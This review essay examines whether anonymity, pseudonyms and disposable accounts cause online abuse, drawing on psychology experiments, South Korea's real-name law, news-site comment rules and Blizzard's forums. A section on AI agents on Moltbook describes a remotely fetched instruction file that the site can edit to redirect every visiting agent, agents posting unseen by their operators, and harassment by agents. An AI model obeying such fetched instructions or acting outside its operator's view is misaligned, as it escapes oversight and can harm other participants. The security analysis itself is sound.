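# Anonymity and abuse online, from multiplayer games to platforms for AI agents

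## Names, pseudonyms and disposable accounts, for people and for AI agents

Online abuse means harassment, insults, threats and hate speech that participants in a game, forum or social network aim at one another. A common explanation is that people act under handles that conceal who they are, and can replace a handle once it has a bad reputation. This should lead to what psychologists call disinhibition, in which people say things online that they would hold back face to face. Some governments and game companies have acted on this explanation by demanding real names or phone numbers from users.

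Since early 2026, the question of whether hiding or replacing a name causes abuse has also applied to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that act without a person approving each action. Agents now post on public sites under their own accounts, which are easy to replace. If disposable names lead people to behave worse, they might do the same to agents, or they might make no difference to a program that has no fear of embarrassment. On 14 November 2026 Matias (2026), a researcher of online moderation, predicted more harassment by agents, both directed and unintentional, and asked whether anyone was collecting examples, which suggests that the evidence on agents is still at an early stage.

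### Three properties of an identity

When people talk about "anonymous accounts", they mix up whether a name hides the person, whether it lasts, and how easily it can be replaced. Anonymity in the strict sense means only that others cannot tell which person or organisation is acting. A pseudonym also hides the person, but it lasts and builds up a history on one platform. A disposable identity is an account that its owner can easily drop and replace, leaving any bad record behind. Accounts combine these properties in different ways.

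| Account | Does it hide the person? | Does it last? | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway forum account | Yes | No, the owner abandons it after a few posts | A minute's work |
| Gamer tag held for years | Yes, from strangers | Yes, with friends and a rank attached | A new tag is cheap, but the owner loses the old one's standing |
| Real-name profile | No | Yes | High if the site checks documents, low if it takes the name on trust |
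| Game account linked to a phone number | From other players, less so from the publisher | Usually | Another phone number |

How hard a gamer tag is to replace depends on the price of a new account and the value of what the owner leaves behind. Everyone registers a new account in the same way, but a tag is disposable for a player who signed up yesterday and not for one who has invested ten years in it. If the account is linked to a phone, opponents still see only a made-up tag, but the publisher has the player's number and can refuse to accept it a second time.

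A real-name rule exposes the person, and if the site checks documents, it also makes a second account hard to get. If abuse falls after such a rule, the drop alone doesn't show whether the cause was exposure or the difficulty of returning under a new account. Comparisons between throwaway accounts and real-name profiles have the same problem, because the two differ in several ways at once.

Costly signalling theory, which comes from evolutionary biology, suggests that these properties matter. In *How online misinformation works*, Marsili (2025) applies it to human speech, arguing that speakers stay truthful largely because listeners punish lying, either by retaliating directly or by remembering, gossiping and no longer listening. A hidden name makes retaliation outside the platform harder, because someone has to find the person first. Loss of reputation requires only a lasting name, so it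 can affect the owner of a long-held pseudonym but not of a throwaway. However, Marsili writes about misinformation and sets aside the penalties for hostile or offensive speech, while granting that they exist, so the argument may not extend to insults. Marsili also notes that a false statement can earn its author credit for loyalty within a group, and an insult could well do the same.

### How an AI agent comes to post

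Many of the agents that post on public sites run on OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger's open-source program, which was earlier called Clawdbot and Moltbot. It runs on the owner's computer, connects to messaging services such as Discord and Signal, and passes incoming messages to a language model, which can read and write files, run commands and call websites. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the text files that give such an agent its character. One holds its persona, one describes its owner, one serves as long-term memory and one lists background tasks. OpenClaw loads them into the model's context at the start of a session, and the agent can edit them.

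Moltbook is a forum for these agents, laid out like Reddit, with posts, threaded comments, votes and topic communities called submolts. People can read it, but it has no button for posting, because agents post through a programming interface. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, described how an agent joined in the first days. The owner sent the agent a one-line message asking it to follow the instructions in a linked text file, the "skill". The skill contained commands for copying it and three companion files onto the owner's machine, and for registering, reading, posting, commenting and founding submolts. The agent signed itself up and sent its owner a claim link, and the owner then proved ownership with a post on X.

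*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program can register an account on Moltbook with one call to its server, without proof of identity. Moltbook checks the owner afterwards, by email and a post on X.

The agent returns to Moltbook because of OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a scheduler that by default wakes the model every 30 minutes and gives it a checklist of recurring tasks. The Moltbook skill directs the agent to add a task to that checklist: if enough time has passed since the last visit, fetch the current instruction file from Moltbook's server, follow it, and record the time. At launch the interval was four hours or more. Moltbook later cut it to 30 minutes, a change Zerhoudi and colleagues date to 5 February 2026. On each visit the agent checks the feed, may comment or post, and then stops.

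Because the agent fetches the file again every time, Moltbook can change the routine of every visiting agent by editing a single page. Willison immediately saw that this would be dangerous if the site's owner turned dishonest or an intruder took over the site. The agent's operator sees little of this activity. A heartbeat run reaches the model much as a user's message would, but in the January 2026 version of OpenClaw that Zhang and colleagues studied, the chat window by default showed neither the prompt nor the steps the model took. OpenClaw also suppressed the agent's reply when the agent concluded that nothing needed attention. An agent could therefore post for days without its operator reading any of the posts.

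Other operators direct their agents closely. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a blogger's tour of the site, supposes that owners' involvement ranges from telling the agent to post about whatever it wants to supplying the text word for word. The post argues that owners can't be dictating everything, because there are too many comments, posted too fast, for people to be behind all of them.

By the three properties, a Moltbook account resembles a pseudonym that its owner can throw away. Its name, profile and score from other agents' votes last as long as the owner wants, and replacing the account takes a call to the server and a new claim. Someone who abandons a gamer tag remains the same person, with the same temper and memories, but an agent's persona and memory are files that its operator can rewrite, delete, or copy to a second agent under another name. An account may therefore last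 while the persona and memory behind it change overnight, or the same persona and memory may continue under a new account.

Moltbook is the best-documented network of this kind, but there are others. Zhang and colleagues list MoltX and Clawk as counterparts of X, Clawnet as a counterpart of LinkedIn, and 4claw and AgentChan as counterparts of 4chan, a forum where users mostly post without a name.

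### Moltbook's launch, sale and present state

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026, after directing his own agent to write the code. Five days after he started work, the site claimed 1.5 million agents, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. The article also pointed out that other networks have spent decades trying to keep bots out, while Moltbook tries to keep humans out. In February the site began setting a puzzle that is easier for a language model than for a person. The puzzle tests whether a program is posting, but not whose program it is.

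Moltbook's early account totals are a poor guide to how many independent participants it had. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported more than 1.6 million registered agents on 5 February, while researchers at the cloud security company Wiz, who had gained access to the site's database, found only about 17,000 human owners. That is over ninety accounts per owner, but the average is misleading because one of the Wiz researchers, Gal Nagli, said he had told his own agent to register a million. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one actor runs many identities to look like many participants. Nagli did it as a demonstration, but other users could have done the same. He also found that an outsider could pose as any agent on the site. Moltbook has since fixed that flaw, but the agent named on a post from the first week may not have written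 it.

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook. It did not disclose the price, and it hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The two were due to start at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, on 16 March, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. In a statement quoted there, Meta praised the founders' approach to connecting agents through an "always-on directory", which suggests that it valued the register of agents at least as much as the conversations. Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* (2026) also describes a network that would let agents verify their identities and perform tasks for people. Within days, users reported that the site had cancelled every agent's access key and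 required a human check before issuing a new one.

Moltbook was still running under Meta in late 2026, but its growth has slowed almost to nothing. At the time of the sale it claimed 2.8 million agents, and owners had verified just under 200,000 of them on X, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’*. On 6 June the site's own counter showed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839, or about 7 per cent, were verified. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments and found about 185,000 active agents behind them. Moltbook says it lets only agents claimed by an owner post, so most of the registered accounts have probably never done anything.

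### Who can answer for a post

When an AI agent insults somebody, the account, the operator, the maker of the model and the platform could each be held responsible.

An AI agent's account is the easiest thing to penalize. Moltbook can restrict or suspend it, and other agents can downvote it. These penalties work only if somebody cares about keeping the account, and the operator may not even notice them.

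The operator, the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent, chose the model, can rewrite the persona file and can switch the agent off. According to DigitalToday's summary of a Business Insider report of 16 March 2026, Moltbook's earlier terms made the agent responsible for its posts, and the revised terms make the human user responsible. *Meta updates Moltbook terms to make users liable for AI agent actions*, an account of the new terms on the site AI News, adds that users accept sole responsibility for what their agents do or fail to do, and that agents have no legal standing. How useful the clause is depends on whether Moltbook can find the operator. Identity binding, which ties an agent's account to an accountable operator, need not be public. A site can know who runs an agent while readers see only the agent's name, much as a game publisher knows a phone number that opponents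 never see. Moltbook ties agents to an email address and an X account, and a person can hold both under a false name.

The model's maker decides in training what the model will tend to write and refuse. The maker can also cut off a customer who uses the model through its servers, but not an operator who has downloaded an open model and runs it at home.

Like any forum, Moltbook hosts and ranks posts, but unlike forums for people, it also writes a checklist for its visitors to carry out. The checklist file includes the line "communities need participation to thrive", so an agent that posts a great deal may be following the site's instructions. Blame for harassment depends on whether it was directed or unintentional. If the operator dictated the insult, the operator is mostly to blame. If nobody asked for it, the persona file, the model's training and the site's instructions may each have contributed,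 and it can be very hard to say how much each did.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory experiments come closest to isolating a cause because researchers assign people at random to act with or without a name and compare what they do. But the sessions are short, and participants seldom have a name they care about keeping. In natural experiments, a country or company changes its rules on names, and researchers compare conduct before and after. These studies cover large populations with real stakes, but a rule change tends to alter several properties of an identity at once, and other events in the same months may also affect conduct.

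Surveys of players measure how common abuse is and how its targets respond, and match records log what players typed or did. Neither is much use by itself for studying the effect of names, since nearly everyone in the sample uses a made-up one. Field tests of moderation, where a platform shows a message or applies a penalty to some users but not others, help evaluate remedies, which can work whatever caused the abuse. Economic models contain no observations of abuse. They derive what self-interested participants would do if they could always leave a bad record behind, which explains why the difficulty or expense of replacing a name might matter more than secrecy.

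Experiments on AI agents have an advantage over those on people, because a researcher can run the same model a thousand times and change only the name it acts under. The model may still behave differently in a test than it does for an operator who has given it a persona file and holds a grudge. Measurements of live agent networks avoid this problem, but a post on Moltbook may come from the model or from its owner. These measurements also depend on toxicity scores, the labels or numbers that classifiers or annotators give to texts. Zerhoudi and colleagues use one label for harassment, insults and hate speech, another for manipulative rhetoric and a third for malicious content such as scams. A total across all three would include much that is not abuse of another participant. Case reports show that something can happen, often in more detail than any dataset, but not how frequently.

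## Laboratory experiments on anonymity and aggression

Psychologists ran laboratory experiments on anonymity long before online games existed, and they still disagree about why it would affect behavior. One view is that people feel less restraint when others cannot identify them. Another is that people who blend into a group follow its norms more closely, so anonymity makes behavior worse only where the norms are bad. Most of the experiments fit the second view better, but the effects are small, and few of the experiments measured anything as serious as a threat or a campaign of harassment.

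### Loosened restraint or closer conformity

*The Online Disinhibition Effect* (Suler, 2004) lists six features of online life that loosen restraint. Anonymity lets people keep what they do online separate from the rest of their lives, so they can disown it. Invisibility means they don't see the other person frown or look bored. Delay lets them post something hostile and leave before a reply arrives. Readers may also hear a message as a voice inside their own head or treat the online world as a game with its own rules, and people fear authority less when they can't see signs of it.

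Suler called it benign disinhibition when people online confess secrets or show unusual generosity, and toxic disinhibition when they turn to insults and threats. He also rejected the idea that people reveal their true selves online. He argued that someone who is gentle in person and vicious in a chat room is showing different sides of one personality in different settings.

The paper is theoretical and contains no data. In *The online disinhibition effect 20 years later* (Cambridge University Press, 2016), Suler conceded that very few experiments demonstrate the effect, although it is the most cited of his ideas about the internet. His account also implies that lasting pseudonyms may not improve behaviour. For Suler, the important factor is whether an act can be traced to the rest of a person's life, and a gamer tag held for ten years may hide the player's job and family just as well as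 a throwaway account does.

The rival account is the social identity model of deindividuation effects, or SIDE, which Stephen Reicher, Russell Spears, Tom Postmes and Martin Lea developed from the late 1980s. "Deindividuation" comes from an older theory, inspired by Gustave Le Bon's 1895 writing on crowds, in which people who are anonymous in a mass lose their self-awareness and with it their inhibitions. SIDE keeps the word for the observed effects but rejects that explanation. Spears and Postmes (2013), in *Group Identity, Social Influence and Collective Action Online*, describe how people who share a group identity and cannot see one another's personal features start to think of themselves and the others as interchangeable members, and then follow the group's norms more closely. Anonymity should therefore make people more courteous in a group that values courtesy and more insulting in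 a group whose members trade insults. Where people have no group in mind, SIDE does not predict closer conformity.

SIDE also considers who can punish whom. Reicher and Levine (1994) asked students about conduct that both students and staff accept, such as missing the odd lecture; conduct that only students accept, such as copying from a friend's essay; and cheating in an exam, which neither group accepts. Students who were anonymous to staff endorsed the copying more readily than those staff could identify. Hardly anyone endorsed the cheating, anonymous or not. Spears and Postmes therefore distinguish anonymity *of* the members within a group, which strengthens its norms, from anonymity *to* an outside authority, which lets members act on norms that the authority would punish.

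Two classic experiments suggested that norms influence aggression. In 1969 Philip Zimbardo asked female students to give what they believed were electric shocks to a confederate. Women in hoods and oversized coats gave longer shocks than those in normal clothes with name tags. Among soldiers, however, identifiable men in uniform gave longer shocks than anonymous ones. In 1979 Johnson and Downing dressed some participants in nurses' uniforms and others in robes like those of the Ku Klux Klan, and those dressed as nurses gave fewer shocks. Huang and Li (2016), in *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts*, take these three results to mean that aggression depends on what the situation and the costume suggest is appropriate.

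### Separating a hidden name from a hidden face

People who chat by text are usually anonymous, invisible and unable to make eye contact. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012), in *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*, varied these three factors independently. They put 142 students in Israel, half of them women, in random pairs and asked each pair to agree by online chat on a solution to a dilemma. Some pairs exchanged identifying details, some could see a side view of each other's bodies by webcam, and some kept up near-constant eye contact through a close-up camera mounted on the computer. The experiment covered all eight combinations of these conditions. The researchers measured flaming, meaning hostile expressions towards the other person, from participants' own reports, expert judges' ratings and an analysis of the text.

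Eye contact was the only factor with a significant effect of its own (F = 3.02, p < 0.01, in a test across all the measures together), although the researchers had expected it to matter least and anonymity most. Anonymity mattered only in combination with eye contact (F = 2.09, p < 0.05). Scientific American reported that participants were twice as likely to be hostile when their eyes were hidden, and that they rarely made threats while they kept eye contact, even if they were anonymous and only their eyes were visible.

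This finding is a problem for the popular version of the disinhibition effect, which blames abuse on people not having to give their names. It is less of a problem for Suler, who had compared typing a message to keeping one's eyes averted. The finding also explains less about games and forums than it seems to. Hardly anyone makes eye contact on a text forum, whatever its policy on names, so eye contact cannot explain why one forum is more abusive than another.

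The null result for anonymity is weak evidence too. The 142 students held 71 conversations, about nine for each of the eight combinations, and a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample that small. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak also defined anonymity as unidentifiability, which covers details such as age, occupation and home town, so the experiment didn't test the effect of names alone. They point out that a person can use a real name online and remain unidentifiable.

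Earlier experiments on flaming produced conflicting results, as small samples tend to do. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak review a 1984 experiment in which people arguing over moral dilemmas flamed more by computer than face to face, and a 2001 study in which people who had disclosed a name or address flamed more than anonymous ones. In another comparison, flaming was rare in every setting but more common in text than by webcam or in person. Definitions also vary. In a master's thesis at the University of Twente, Rüsel found at least one incivility in 43 per cent of replies, using a definition that included hyperbole, provocative punctuation and writing in capitals.

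### Whether anonymous groups follow their norms

The experiments behind SIDE mostly concern opinions, not insults. In the first one on computer communication, published in 1990, Spears and two colleagues had 48 psychology students discuss topics by computer, either in separate rooms or facing one another in the same laboratory. They told every student what psychology students typically thought about each topic. They also told some that the study was about psychology students as a group, and others that it was about individual personalities. The students who were isolated and thinking of themselves as psychology students moved closest to the typical view. Isolation pushed those thinking of themselves as individuals away from that view. A simple loss of restraint doesn't explain why isolation would have opposite effects on the two groups.

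Postmes, Spears and colleagues (2001) had groups discuss a hospital's problems after a word puzzle that subtly primed them to think about either efficiency or patient care. Groups whose members saw no portraits of one another leaned further towards the primed value than groups with portraits. In a follow-up, the researchers primed two of each group's four members with efficiency, and the other two adopted that value from them, but mainly in the anonymous groups. A norm can therefore spread from part of a group to the rest within a single discussion.

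A 1998 meta-analysis by Postmes and Spears combined 60 such studies, most of them done offline. *Disputing deindividuation* (Reicher, Spears and Postmes, 2016) reports that the overall effect of deindividuation on norm-breaking was close to zero, and that anonymity increased people's adherence to the norms of the particular group or situation. All three researchers helped to create SIDE, so independent confirmation carries more weight. Huang and Li provided this for online settings with a meta-analysis of 23 effects from 13 journal articles, which measured conformity to a group norm as a correlation.

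| What the researchers hid in the anonymous condition | Effects | Participants | Average correlation with conformity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures or video of the other members | 13 | 825 | 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.48 |
| Their physical presence in the room | 4 | 247 | 0.05 | −0.19 to 0.29 |
| Personal details such as hobbies | 6 | 970 | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.12 |
| All three kinds together | 23 | 2,042 | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.24 |

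The overall correlation is positive, as SIDE predicts, but it is only 0.16, which means anonymity accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in conformity. Nearly all of the effect comes from hiding faces. Withholding personal details, the closest of the three to hiding a name, made almost no difference, though Huang and Li warn that the last two categories rest on few studies. Individual results ranged from −0.41 to 0.76, and chance explains only about a quarter of that spread. Eight of the thirteen articles are by either Spears and Postmes with various colleagues or the communication researcher Eun-Ju Lee. The analysis also excludes unpublished work, which may have inflated the average.

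The effect may be stronger when there is a rival group. The average correlation was 0.22 where participants knew that another group existed and 0.10 where they did not, although the two intervals overlap. Such a difference would matter in team games, where there is always an opposing side. One of the pooled experiments points to an exception: when a group's identity developed from its members' own contributions rather than being assigned, anonymity reduced adherence to the norms. Small guilds whose players know each other well may work the same way. If so, their members would follow the guild's norms less if they became anonymous to one another.

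### Anonymity combined with a hostile example

Few experiments measure aggression while varying both anonymity and the conduct of other people. Rösner and Krämer did this in *Verbal Venting in the Social Web* (2016), where participants commented on a blog, anonymously or identifiably, beneath earlier comments that were either aggressive or civil. Participants used more aggressive language when the earlier comments were aggressive. Anonymity had no direct effect, and anonymous participants showed only a tendency to copy the aggressive tone more closely, as SIDE predicts.

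Zimmerman and Ybarra (2016), in *Online Aggression*, reported somewhat different results. Participants played a word-unscrambling game in groups and then wrote blog posts after seeing either a neutral or an aggressive example. Anonymous players were more aggressive than identifiable ones, both in what they felt tempted to do and in what they wrote. The size of that gap seemed to depend on which example they had seen. Other people's behaviour mattered in both experiments, but the results differ on whether anonymity has any effect on its own.

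The best evidence that anonymity loosens restraint comes from economics. In a dictator game, one person decides how to split a sum of money and the other has to accept the split. In *Why Does Anonymity Make Us Misbehave*, Krysowski and Tremewan (2020) ran two such games with different degrees of anonymity to test whether anonymous people hold laxer norms or hold the same norms but care less about them. They asked participants what they considered acceptable and estimated how much money people would give up to act acceptably. Anonymous dictators made more unfair splits, and a large drop in how much they cared about the norms explained this. Women judged an unfair split less acceptable, not more, when the dictator was unidentified.

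This doesn't necessarily contradict SIDE, in which anonymity strengthens the influence of norms, because a dictator splitting money with a stranger isn't acting as part of a group. Huang and Li trace the distinction to a 1955 experiment in which people judging alone followed others' opinions more when they were identifiable, while people who formed a group followed the majority more when they were anonymous. If that holds online, anonymity could have opposite effects on a lone commenter and a member of an established community.

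The results for groups therefore favour SIDE over a general loss of restraint. Spears and Postmes add that in several studies that measured self-awareness directly, anonymity within a group did not reduce it, and low self-awareness was not associated with uninhibited behaviour. The disinhibition account still has some support from cases where no group norm applies and from the Zimmerman and Ybarra result. Experiments testing the two accounts have not found a large effect from hiding a name alone.

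Game researchers tend to use both explanations. Kowert and Cook, in *The toxicity of our (Sim) Cities*, attribute abuse to feeling free from consequences and to a shared "gamer" identity whose norms can include griefing and harassment. They cite a study of ice hockey fans who insulted the opposing team less when fellow fans punished the insults, and more when nobody did. Reicher and his co-authors reach a similar practical conclusion, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, that the remedy for bad conduct in groups is to challenge the toxic norms.

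### What a single session leaves out

Laboratory experiments can compare hidden names with visible ones, but they cannot separate the effects of a pseudonym from those of a disposable identity, because participants in a short session seldom have a name worth protecting. This limitation applies even to experiments on pseudonyms. In a 2023 dissertation, Wertz gave small groups aggressive or unaggressive usernames and avatars before a political discussion, to test whether people act in character with the name they carry. Because the researcher assigned the names, participants had not built a reputation under them.

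Spears and Postmes argue that complete anonymity is rare online and that people mostly use pseudonyms, which others may be able to trace. In their view, what matters is how a site represents its members. If they are right, people should follow a board's norms more closely when every post carries the same label than when regulars recognise each other's handles, even if legal names are hidden in both cases. Experiments that vary how uniform the members look partly support this, but they don't follow the same people long enough for handles to become recognisable.

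In repeated play, unlike in a single laboratory session, players meet the same opponents again, hold grudges, retaliate, and learn over weeks of matches what other players tolerate. A norm that an experimenter introduces with a word puzzle may not affect people in the same way as one that a community has enforced for years. Laboratory participants also know that a researcher is reading what they write, so they are anonymous only to each other. This probably keeps the worst abuse out of the data, as do the ethics rules that stop researchers from provoking real threats.

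The samples are mostly students in their twenties, and the measurements often miss distinctions that the theories depend on. Kim, Ellithorpe and Burt (2023) reviewed research on digital aggression and found that studies have rarely distinguished technical anonymity, where identifying information is absent, from social anonymity, where people only feel unidentifiable. The studies also don't usually separate being anonymous oneself from facing anonymous others. Many rely on people's own reports of their aggression.

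Ma and Zhang's *Online Media Characteristics of Cyberbullying* pooled 97 studies published between 2004 and 2025, with 248,316 participants, to examine how six characteristics of online media use relate to bullying others. Even with a sample this large, the results are correlations, and people who already want to bully may choose media that make it easy. An experiment would avoid that problem, but to test disposable identities it would have to give participants an account worth keeping, let some of them replace it easily, and wait to see who did. Governments that imposed real-name rules on existing sites did at least change the conditions for people who already had accounts there.

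## Natural experiments with real-name rules and account checks

From July 2007 to August 2012, South Korea required large websites to check the identity of anyone who posted, on the theory that people write less abuse when someone can find out who they are. American news sites changed their rules between 2011 and 2014, and game companies considered or adopted similar measures. Nobody assigned users to the old or new rules at random, so each result depends on a comparison with another site, year or group of people.

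### South Korea's identity checks

The Korean rule began with a 2004 amendment to the election law. According to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, the amendment made people submit their national identification numbers before posting on election-related sites, because incumbent politicians worried about how online speech would affect results. Around 2005 anonymous users exposed and attacked several private citizens, and the legislature extended the checks to general message boards. The Constitutional Court of Korea recounts the rule's history in its later review, *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2*. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153.

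People could still post under nicknames, but the site had to verify them first, usually by having a credit-rating agency match a name to a resident registration number. It had to keep the record until six months after the post came down. Readers saw nothing new, but the police could learn the name behind a post. Cho and Kim note in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* that most large Korean sites already checked registration numbers at sign-up, so existing members had to do nothing more. For them the law was mainly a reminder that the authorities could trace them.

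Cho and Kim compared two political forums during the 60 days before the law took effect and the 60 days after. One forum, on a leading portal, used nicknames, while the other, on a newspaper's site, had always shown real names, so the law should have made little difference there. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words and, separately, any of 52 slanderous expressions, and repeated the count for the same weeks of 2006. On the nickname forum, the share of posts with a swear word fell from 5.2 to 3.7 per cent, whereas in 2006 it had risen from 6.0 to 6.7 per cent. On the real-name forum, it stayed at 4.7 per cent.

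By the paper's counts, the share of slanderous posts on the nickname forum fell from 31 per cent to about 28 per cent, although the paper gives the later figure as 22.7 per cent. The list of terms counted as slander included a vulgar nickname for the president, so it partly measures rudeness about politicians, who are not participants in the forum. Korea was also heading for a presidential election in December 2007, and the 2006 figures can't correct for that.

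It is less clear that the law stopped people who already swore from doing so again. Of 199 people who swore on the nickname forum in the month before the law took effect, 31.7 per cent swore again in the month after. Of 378 people who swore in July 2006, 30.2 per cent swore again the next month. Cho and Kim also report that light posters became less likely to swear again and heavy posters more likely, but their regression compares each group of 2007 users with all the 2006 users together. Heavy posters have more chances to swear again with or without the law, so the law may not explain the difference. The overall fall in swearing probably came from people swearing less often, or from fewer people starting to.

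A later comparison, however, found more abuse on sites that checked identities. By the general election of April 2012, the regulator had announced that it would repeal the law, and some news sites had already stopped checking. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, examined 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during the campaign. Swearing or name-calling appeared in 18.1 per cent of comments on the five sites that still verified users and in 11.5 per cent on the other 21. Identity checks are unlikely to have made people ruder. Cho and Kwon treat the sites' choice as random, but readers differ between sites, and people who wrote ten or more comments supplied nearly half of the comments on the verifying sites and a fifth of those elsewhere. Still, a strong deterrent effect should have shown up even in this rough comparison.

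Poynter (2012) reported that the regulator's own research found only a 0.9 per cent fall in malicious comments, and the court saw no evidence in that research of a significant drop in insulting or libellous posts. On 23 August 2012 the judges unanimously struck the rule down. They reasoned that investigators could often trace offenders by network address, that an abuser could use someone else's name and number, and that users were moving to foreign sites beyond the reach of Korean law.

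They also objected to how much personal data sites had to store. Hackers had shown the risk in July 2011, when they took the records of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. Sites had been collecting registration numbers before the law, so it was not the only reason such records existed. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021) ended the election-time checks as well. However, Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* reports that in December 2022 the court voted five to four to uphold checks on message boards run by public institutions.

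### The Huffington Post's three stages

The Huffington Post, an American news site, changed its comment rules twice in about six months. Until December 2013, people could comment under as many names as they liked, real or made up. The site then required them to authenticate their accounts through Facebook, but still let them display a made-up name. In June 2014 it moved to Facebook's own comment system, which showed each person's Facebook name and picture. Arianna Huffington had defended ending anonymous comments by saying that freedom of expression belongs to "people who stand up for what they say", according to The Japan Times' *Banish trolls but the net needs anonymity* (2013). Her argument supports requiring real names, but the December change mostly made accounts harder to replace.

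Moore, Naughton and Fredheim (2015), in *Anonymity and Online Commenting*, analysed 42 million comments from before and after that change. People posted far less and behaved better, partly because the worst offenders left and partly because those who stayed moderated their tone. Moore later explained in The Conversation that the team had counted swear words and offensive terms, admittedly a crude measure. The article likens the improvement among those who stayed to the theory that tidying up a neighbourhood reduces crime. SIDE, which emphasises group norms, would predict something similar.

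Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, compared the pseudonym stage with the other two using 45 million comments and a measure called cognitive complexity, which is a sum of standardised word counts. A comment scores higher for long words and for words such as "because" and "perhaps", and lower for negations and expressions of certainty. Complexity peaked in the first half of 2014, under lasting pseudonyms. Among the 47,657 people who commented both before and after the December change, it rose by 0.24 points. This was a noticeable change, since speakers from government and opposition parties in the Swiss parliament differ by 0.32 points on the same kind of measure. Complexity fell after the move to Facebook names, though not as far as its level under easy anonymity. Fredheim and Moore (2015), in *Talking Politics Online*, likewise found much more reason-giving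 under pseudonyms than in either other stage.

These results favour lasting pseudonyms for the quality of argument, but a complex comment can still be abusive. The figures on swearing cover only the December change, so they don't show how abuse changed once Facebook names appeared.

The evidence on the June change is weaker for other reasons too. Moore and colleagues could match only 8,805 people before and after the change, all of whom had already been using their Facebook picture on the site. Facebook's system also meant that commenters' friends might see what they wrote. People who start writing for friends may stop giving reasons to strangers, whether or not their real names are shown.

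### Pseudonyms and Facebook names on other sites

A discussion site for military professionals also banned anonymous posts and later pseudonyms. A 2005 study of the site by Kilner and Hoadley, cited in Omernick and Sood's *The Impact of Anonymity in Online Communities*, found that the first ban almost eradicated negative comments and the second had no noticeable effect. This is the most direct evidence that lasting pseudonyms can curb negative comments as well as real names do. But military professionals writing for colleagues may care more about their standing than the average commenter does, even under a pseudonym.

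Omernick and Sood studied TechCrunch, a technology news site that switched in March 2011 from a comment system allowing anonymous posts to Facebook's. They collected nearly 195,000 comments from before the switch and 295,000 from after it. Swear words fell from 20 to 17 in every ten thousand words.

| Commenters on TechCrunch | Swear words, % of all words | Anger words, % of all words |
|---|---|---|
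| Before: anonymous | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Before: pseudonym | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Before: name linked to Facebook | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| After: Facebook account | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| After: email address only | 0.22 | 0.60 |

Before the switch, commenters with pseudonyms already swore as little as the average commenter did afterwards. Those who had linked their Facebook names under the old system swore about as much as the anonymous commenters, which is odd if a visible name restrains people. But they were a small group, and their difference from the pseudonymous commenters was not statistically significant. The samples from before and after the switch also cover different articles and a changing readership.

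### Aggression under a real name

On the German petition site openPetition, commenters who showed their names used slightly more offensive words than those who didn't. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions from 2010 to 2013. The site asked all signers for their real names and addresses and let them choose whether readers would see the name or only a postal code. About a fifth of the comments contained at least one of the 1,481 offensive words in the study's list.

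Rost and colleagues attribute this to the commenters' motives. Someone who believes a politician or company has broken a moral rule sees an insult as justified punishment, and it carries more weight with a name attached. When they controlled for the type of petition and commenter, the gap appeared mainly when the topic was controversial, newspapers had called it a scandal, or the commenter wrote about fairness.

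The effect was tiny, a difference of 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, and people chose whether to show their names. Bolder people may have been both angrier and more willing to show them. Most petitions also targeted institutions, so the comments were seldom abuse of another participant. One clear advantage over the Korean comparisons is that the site held a name and address for everybody, so this comparison separates the effect of public display from that of traceability fairly well. It does not support the idea that public display reduces aggression.

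Cho and Kwon's Korean data suggest the opposite. Swearing or name-calling appeared in 10.7 per cent of comments that people posted through a social media account with their profile visible, and in 17.0 per cent of other comments. Here too, people chose how to log in. One frequent commenter without a social media login wrote 48 comments, 32 of them abusive, while another who used one wrote 119, none of them abusive. After Cho and Kwon matched commenters by how much they wrote, the difference was still statistically significant overall. Within the separate groups of light, moderate and heavy posters, it was significant only for the moderate ones, who had posted four to nine comments.

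### Blizzard's forums and phone numbers

The game company Blizzard announced on 6 July 2010 that players would have to use their real names on its official forums, including those for World of Warcraft and the forthcoming StarCraft II. It hoped the rule would improve behaviour. Game Informer's *Blizzard Stops Plan To Force Real IDs In Forums* (2010) reported more than 44,000 replies in three days, most of them opposed. Blizzard dropped the plan on 9 July. During the protest, a Blizzard employee who posted as Bashiok gave his real name to show that there was nothing to fear. Players used it to find a lot of personal information about him, according to bit-tech's *Blizzard scraps Real ID forum plans* (2010).

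Because the rule never took effect, it produced no data on abuse. The episode does show that a real name gives a harasser something to search for, a risk that studies of swearing leave out. Blizzard instead chose to identify players on its new forums by their StarCraft II username and a character code, as PC Gamer's *Blizzard backtrack on forum RealID requirements* reported. This links a post to a game account without revealing the player's real name.

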